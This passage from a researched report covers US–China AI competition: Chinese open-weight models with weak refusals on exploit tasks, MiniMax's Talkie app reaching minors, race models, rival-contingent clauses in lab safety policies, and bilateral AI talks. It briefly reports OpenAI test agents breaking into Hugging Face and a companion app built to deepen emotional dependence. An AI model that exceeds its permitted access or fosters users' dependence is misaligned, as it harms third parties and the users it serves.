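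Open weights help defenders most when those defenders have staff to check and fix the flaws the model finds. Large companies have such staff, and many of these companies could get access to a restricted American model anyway. GLM-5.3 gives small organisations more access that they didn't already have, but they are slower to fix their systems and more exposed to attackers who use the model.

### Talkie and its users' ages

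MiniMax's trouble with companion apps began before any of the models in these tests existed. Its first app, Glow, disappeared from Chinese app stores in March 2023. People in the industry suspected sexually explicit chats were the reason, but the authorities never gave one. MiniMax had launched one successor, Talkie, by June and launched another, Xingye, in September.

Apple removed Talkie from the App Store worldwide in November 2026, citing sexual content. ABC News and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism had collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

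Apple removed MiniMax's Talkie from the App Store after reporters conducting a child-safety investigation asked it for comment. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites tracking data showing that the app disappeared from all 51 national versions of the store on 17 and 18 November, a week before the investigation came out. Copies already on people's phones kept working. On 24 November Talkie was still on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. By 27 November users in Britain and Australia could no longer open the app or its website.

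Both app stores rated Talkie for adults only, but the app's own minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country. Users stated their own ages, so there was hardly any barrier in practice, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). MiniMax had not responded to Reuters, the newspaper's source, when the story appeared.

The apps Talkie and Xingye together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, and Talkie still had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026. Internal documents reportedly showed that users spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the two apps, and that MiniMax had designed Talkie to deepen people's emotional attachment. With a strict age check, MiniMax would have lost some of its most devoted users.

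The investigation relied on parents' accounts, which can show that abusive chats happened but not how common they were. MiniMax would need to search its own records to find out how common they were. But the company could have known without a survey that an adult product with millions of users and no real age check was very likely to reach children.

A few months earlier, in July 2026, Chinese authorities had banned intimate relationships between companion apps and minors and told companies to limit emotional dependence. The rules covered Xingye. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off similar features in their own apps, which angered many adult users who had grown attached to their characters. The rules were aimed at domestic apps, so Talkie's foreign users depended on MiniMax, the app stores and their own governments for protection.

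American companies have had similar failures. Character.AI, which makes a rival companion app, faces several lawsuits in the United States over its chatbots' conversations with minors. Governments criticised Elon Musk's Grok in 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

### The exposure of MiniMax users' data

In the same week as the reports on Talkie, MiniMax faced a separate accusation about its cloud service. On 26 November, Reuters cited a researcher who said unidentified outsiders had obtained data from the company. The researcher's employer, the American cybersecurity firm Dragos, said users' prompts and confidential information were leaking from MiniMax's servers.

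Prompts can be very sensitive. A programmer may paste in a password or unpublished code, and someone talking to an AI companion may describe an illness or an affair. There is no public count of the people affected, and Dragos has not shown whether anyone used the data to do harm.

A customer who runs MiniMax's open weights on a private server would avoid this problem, because the prompts never reach the company. Downloaded weights are safer for the user in this respect, although they are harder for anyone else to control.

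### Which failures came from haste

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a fixed schedule leaving too little time to retrain a model's refusals and test them again. The two governments' testers reported on 23 July that its safeguards did not prevent attempts to write exploits, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, on 27 July, as it had announced. Moonshot could have waited, but it had a reasonable argument for going ahead, because the same testers had found K3 well behind the US frontier in hacking.

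Haste is a less convincing explanation for GLM-5.3's lack of refusals. CAISI reported on 8 July that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the exploit tasks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about seven weeks later, after spending the last two weeks on safety work. Irregular then found no refusals in its 13 scenarios either. Seven weeks should have been enough for some improvement if Z.ai had wanted the model to refuse such work. It may have decided against refusals because they would have made GLM-5.3 much less useful to the security teams it was trying to attract.

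Z.ai's pace probably affected how well it understood the model, whose hacking skill had grown faster than the company expected. With more time, Z.ai could have brought in outside testers before the launch and learned about the broken instructions then instead of from a report in October.

More time between releases does not by itself make a model less dangerous. Moonshot took longer to release Kimi K3.1 Pro than any earlier model and deliberately reduced its hacking data, but it still performed about as well as Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated networks. A slower schedule also would not let Moonshot recall weights it has published.

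Talkie's failure had little to do with the speed of model releases. MiniMax launched the app only about three months after Glow disappeared, so it may have rushed the first version. But by November 2026, it had had more than three years to add a proper age check. The model race may have distracted managers from an older product, but a simpler explanation is that Talkie earned money from long conversations.

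The data exposure can't be assigned to either group yet because neither MiniMax nor Dragos has published a cause. A company that changes its systems every few weeks has more chances to leave a server open by mistake, but slower-moving companies make the same mistake.

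## How Chinese competition affects safety decisions at US labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that let them take fewer precautions if their rivals do. These policies refer to competitors in general, not to China, and there is little public evidence that the release of a Chinese model has made either company drop a particular safeguard. Chinese models have more visibly affected arguments about regulation, access to American models capable of hacking, and some US companies' decisions to publish model weights.

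### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can erode safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

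A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other side winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

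The lead is the difference in capability between the first team and the second. With enmity 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%. With the lead still at 0.3, halving the enmity to 0.5 returns the risk to 40%.

The formula follows from the second team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.6. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety below 0.3, so winning is worth at most 0.3 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, so losing is also worth 0.3 to it. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its safety enough to overtake, and the leader would have to cut its own safety to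 stay ahead.

In the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-place team is then usually closer to the leader. With enmity 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Surprisingly, the risks fall to 50% and 80% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Real AI companies know a lot about one another's capabilities, since anyone can look up their models' scores and download many of the Chinese models.

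### Where the model fits badly

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can convert a four-month lead into a number between 0 and 1, and the model describes a single race with one winner. But Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic release new AI models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up when it releases its next one.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models an AI race as a series of rounds. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions or ignore them and move faster, and the teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that moves 1.5 times as fast as its only rival gets 60% of the market in that round. Skipping precautions therefore increases a team's market share immediately, but the chance of disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped them.

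In both race models, only the winner can cause a disaster. But a company in second or tenth place can release an open-weight model that helps criminals, and an American lab can't prevent that harm by staying ahead. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models at hacking, but its weak safeguards still mattered.

The 2013 model also fixes each team's capability in advance. But followers learn from the leader's published methods and sometimes from its AI models' answers, so a leader that speeds up also helps its rivals. The leader therefore gains less from skipping precautions than the 2013 model implies.

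Some safety precautions, such as training an agent to obey a customer's restrictions, also help a company sell its models. Others lose business. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 because American models refused its requests.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a two-player race. An unsafe move gave a player a larger immediate reward and brought them closer to the finish, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to take more risks. A game between individuals is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that the pressure to take risks is greatest on whoever is behind. In the race between the US and China, that is usually the Chinese labs, although an American lab can also fall behind another American lab.

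### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards the company needs before it releases a dangerous model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", provided that overall risk doesn't increase, The Decoder reports. The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

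Anthropic had similar clauses earlier in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces them through successive versions of the policy. The first version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened the exception considerably.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
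| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a bad actor recklessly heading for a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections | Lower its own protections, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements if overall risk doesn't rise |
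| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Stop delaying a "highly capable" model for safety reasons |

None of these conditions is specific to a country, but Chinese open-weight models could easily meet OpenAI's. GLM-5.3 arguably did in August 2026. OpenAI's limit on overall risk may not restrain the company much in such a case, because it could argue that its own model adds little danger once attackers can download a similar one.

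Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro works in the opposite direction, since a more dangerous American release raises Moonshot's limit. If Moonshot then publishes weights with weak safeguards, OpenAI has grounds to relax its own requirements. Overall risk could therefore rise even if both companies followed their rules exactly.

In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post warning about open-weight models, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was strengthening its safety requirements because its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. The accident had shown that OpenAI underestimated its models. The post gives no sign that Chinese competition affected the company's safety decisions.

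### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's old policy implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If a careful developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

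Anthropic changed its rules before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for, and repeated that statement in version 3.4 of the policy, from July.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Even a long laboratory trial on biological risks had produced ambiguous results.
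- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were putting competitiveness and growth first.
- One company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND called the highest level of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible".

Neither the announcement nor the policy's explanation of the change mentions China or a Chinese company. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

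Anthropic was certainly thinking about Chinese labs, because it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude the day before. But their models were months behind Claude on broad tests, so "blazing ahead" describes OpenAI and Google better. Without Chinese competitors, Anthropic would still have had most of its stated reasons for the change.

Chinese labs could affect Anthropic's safety decisions more under its new policy. The policy includes two promises about "highly capable" models, which Anthropic originally defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Under one promise, if Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This is close to the rule in the 2013 model, where safety depends on the lead.

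The second promise applies only if every competitor that has highly capable models, or is about to, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match them, delaying its own models if necessary. If Moonshot built such a model without publishing a convincing safety case, the promise would no longer require Anthropic to match OpenAI and Google, however careful they were.

Reactions to the change were mixed. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. Williams and Freund were worried at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

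Critics say Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes companies can't solve the problem alone. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports.

### Who gets the hacking models

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still limited the release of a model. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026).

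This decision only partly fits the race model. Anthropic had a comfortable lead over Chinese labs in hacking, so it had less to lose by waiting. But it was willing to wait even though OpenAI, a close American rival, released GPT-5.5 that same month, and that model had also made a big jump in hacking ability.

Since then, OpenAI has given vetted defenders more access to its own hacking models. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GLM-5.2 had come out about a week earlier. On 10 August OpenAI added two levels of access for approved users and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It justified this in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) by citing how fast such capabilities are spreading.

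The reasoning is sound, because keeping a strong hacking model from hospitals and software makers protects nobody if attackers will soon be able to download a similar one. Chinese releases probably influenced this safety decision, although OpenAI doesn't name them as the cause. OpenAI gave more vetted users access without opening the models to everyone. The same argument could later support a general release, since each new open-weight model reduces the extra harm that a closed model of similar ability can do.

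Brockman's post of 17 August repeats the argument. He doesn't name China or Z.ai, but his post links to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out. His warning is useful to defenders and is also good marketing for OpenAI. He advises companies to use AI to find and fix their flaws quickly, and recommends OpenAI's products while acknowledging that competitors' tools would also work. He doesn't ask for lighter regulation or a ban on open weights.

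### China in the debate over rules

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws, which it said could weaken the United States against China. US officials have made similar arguments. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump also described a race with adversaries.

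Anthropic mostly cites China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an April 2025 essay that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn to understand their models. The 2013 model supports this argument, because a larger lead allows more safety. But the lead improves safety only if the leading company uses the extra time for that purpose and other American labs do the same.

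In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios contrasts this estimate with Kimi K3, which launched ten weeks later and rivalled the best US models on important benchmarks. K3 is poor evidence against the estimate, because it was much weaker at hacking than those benchmarks suggested. GLM-5.3, which came out in August, was a better reason to doubt it.

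Open weights pose a different problem for regulators. Most safety policy assumes that a few companies control the strongest models, so governments can require those companies to filter requests or check their customers. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, argues that releases like K3 completely change this. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allies as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious users.

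OpenAI is similarly pessimistic about containment in its cybersecurity action plan. It calls the lead of democratic societies "temporary" and asks whether they can turn that lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors catch up.

Chinese competition doesn't always lead American companies to ask for fewer rules. Around the time of K3's launch, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to test frontier models, according to Clark. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become compulsory. Thirty days is an eighth to a quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead over China, so US labs could wait that long and still be ahead. They may be less willing to wait if an American competitor refuses to take part.

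### American companies publishing weights

American companies can also compete with cheap Chinese models by giving away their own. The Trump administration encouraged this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, partly because it wanted other countries to build on American models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model designed for customers to adapt, and Nvidia was rapidly expanding its open Nemotron family. Axios describes both as part of an American effort to fight back.

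These companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run models themselves. But publishing weights is a safety decision whatever the motive, because the developer can't undo it. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their most capable models closed, so Chinese competition has not changed how the most dangerous American systems are released.

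### How much of the pressure comes from China

OpenAI and Anthropic probably put more pressure on each other than any Chinese lab does. They sell to many of the same companies and release their main models at nearly the same pace. Even when K3 came out, GPT-5.6 Sol scored closer to Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index than K3 did.

In the 2013 model, only the gap between the first two teams affects the leader's safety. If both are American, a Chinese team in third place makes no difference. This assumes that all teams have the same enmity. If an American rival is 0.2 behind with enmity 0.4, and a Chinese rival is 0.5 behind with enmity 1, dividing each lead by the enmity gives 0.5 in both cases. The Chinese rival then limits the leader's safety as much as the American one, despite being further behind. National rivalry could therefore matter even when the Chinese models are clearly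 behind.

Competition among US labs explains some lapses in their safety reporting more easily than Chinese competition does. In spring 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 less than three weeks apart, both without the usual safety documents.

The China argument is also suspect because it can support so many different requests. OpenAI used it to oppose state laws and Anthropic used it to support chip controls, and each policy would help the company that proposed it. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, disputed the premise, telling Axios in June that China lacked the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. K3's release three weeks later made that claim look too confident, at least for a while.

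Chinese competition may be a convenient argument against slowing down, but the argument is partly right. If US labs stopped development for a year and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs would probably take the lead. This is a good objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a few weeks of testing or to publishing test results, which would reduce the current US lead only slightly.

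*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and leave out the added danger when they describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing also makes the opponent more likely to race, so an American lab that cuts safety to stay ahead may be adding to the competitive pressure it faces.

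*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research. It also warns that officials might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

The Chinese labs face the same pressure from one another, as the fall in Z.ai's shares after K3 showed. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Z.ai and Moonshot would have strong reasons to keep releasing. In one of the newer models surveyed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed, which suggests that the number of labs matters as well as their nationality.

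### Talks between the two governments

The US and China began to discuss AI risks more formally in 2026, but they have not announced shared limits on training or releasing models. Officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

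*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on that term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The statements are otherwise nearly identical, and both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

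The incident channel is the more practical result. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese firm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident. The channel can keep an accident from becoming a wider conflict, but it wouldn't have delayed GLM-5.3 or improved its safeguards. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

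Both statements promised another exchange in or by November. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither government is known to have announced a limit as a result.

Theoretical models have conflicting implications for how much the two sides should tell each other. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The second result is probably more relevant to negotiations, because neither country would trust a limit that it couldn't check.

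The US government can currently check Chinese models more easily than China can check American ones. CAISI can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and test it on its own servers, while Chinese officials can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6. Neither government can see much of what the other country's labs are doing with unreleased models, which a shared limit would also need to cover.
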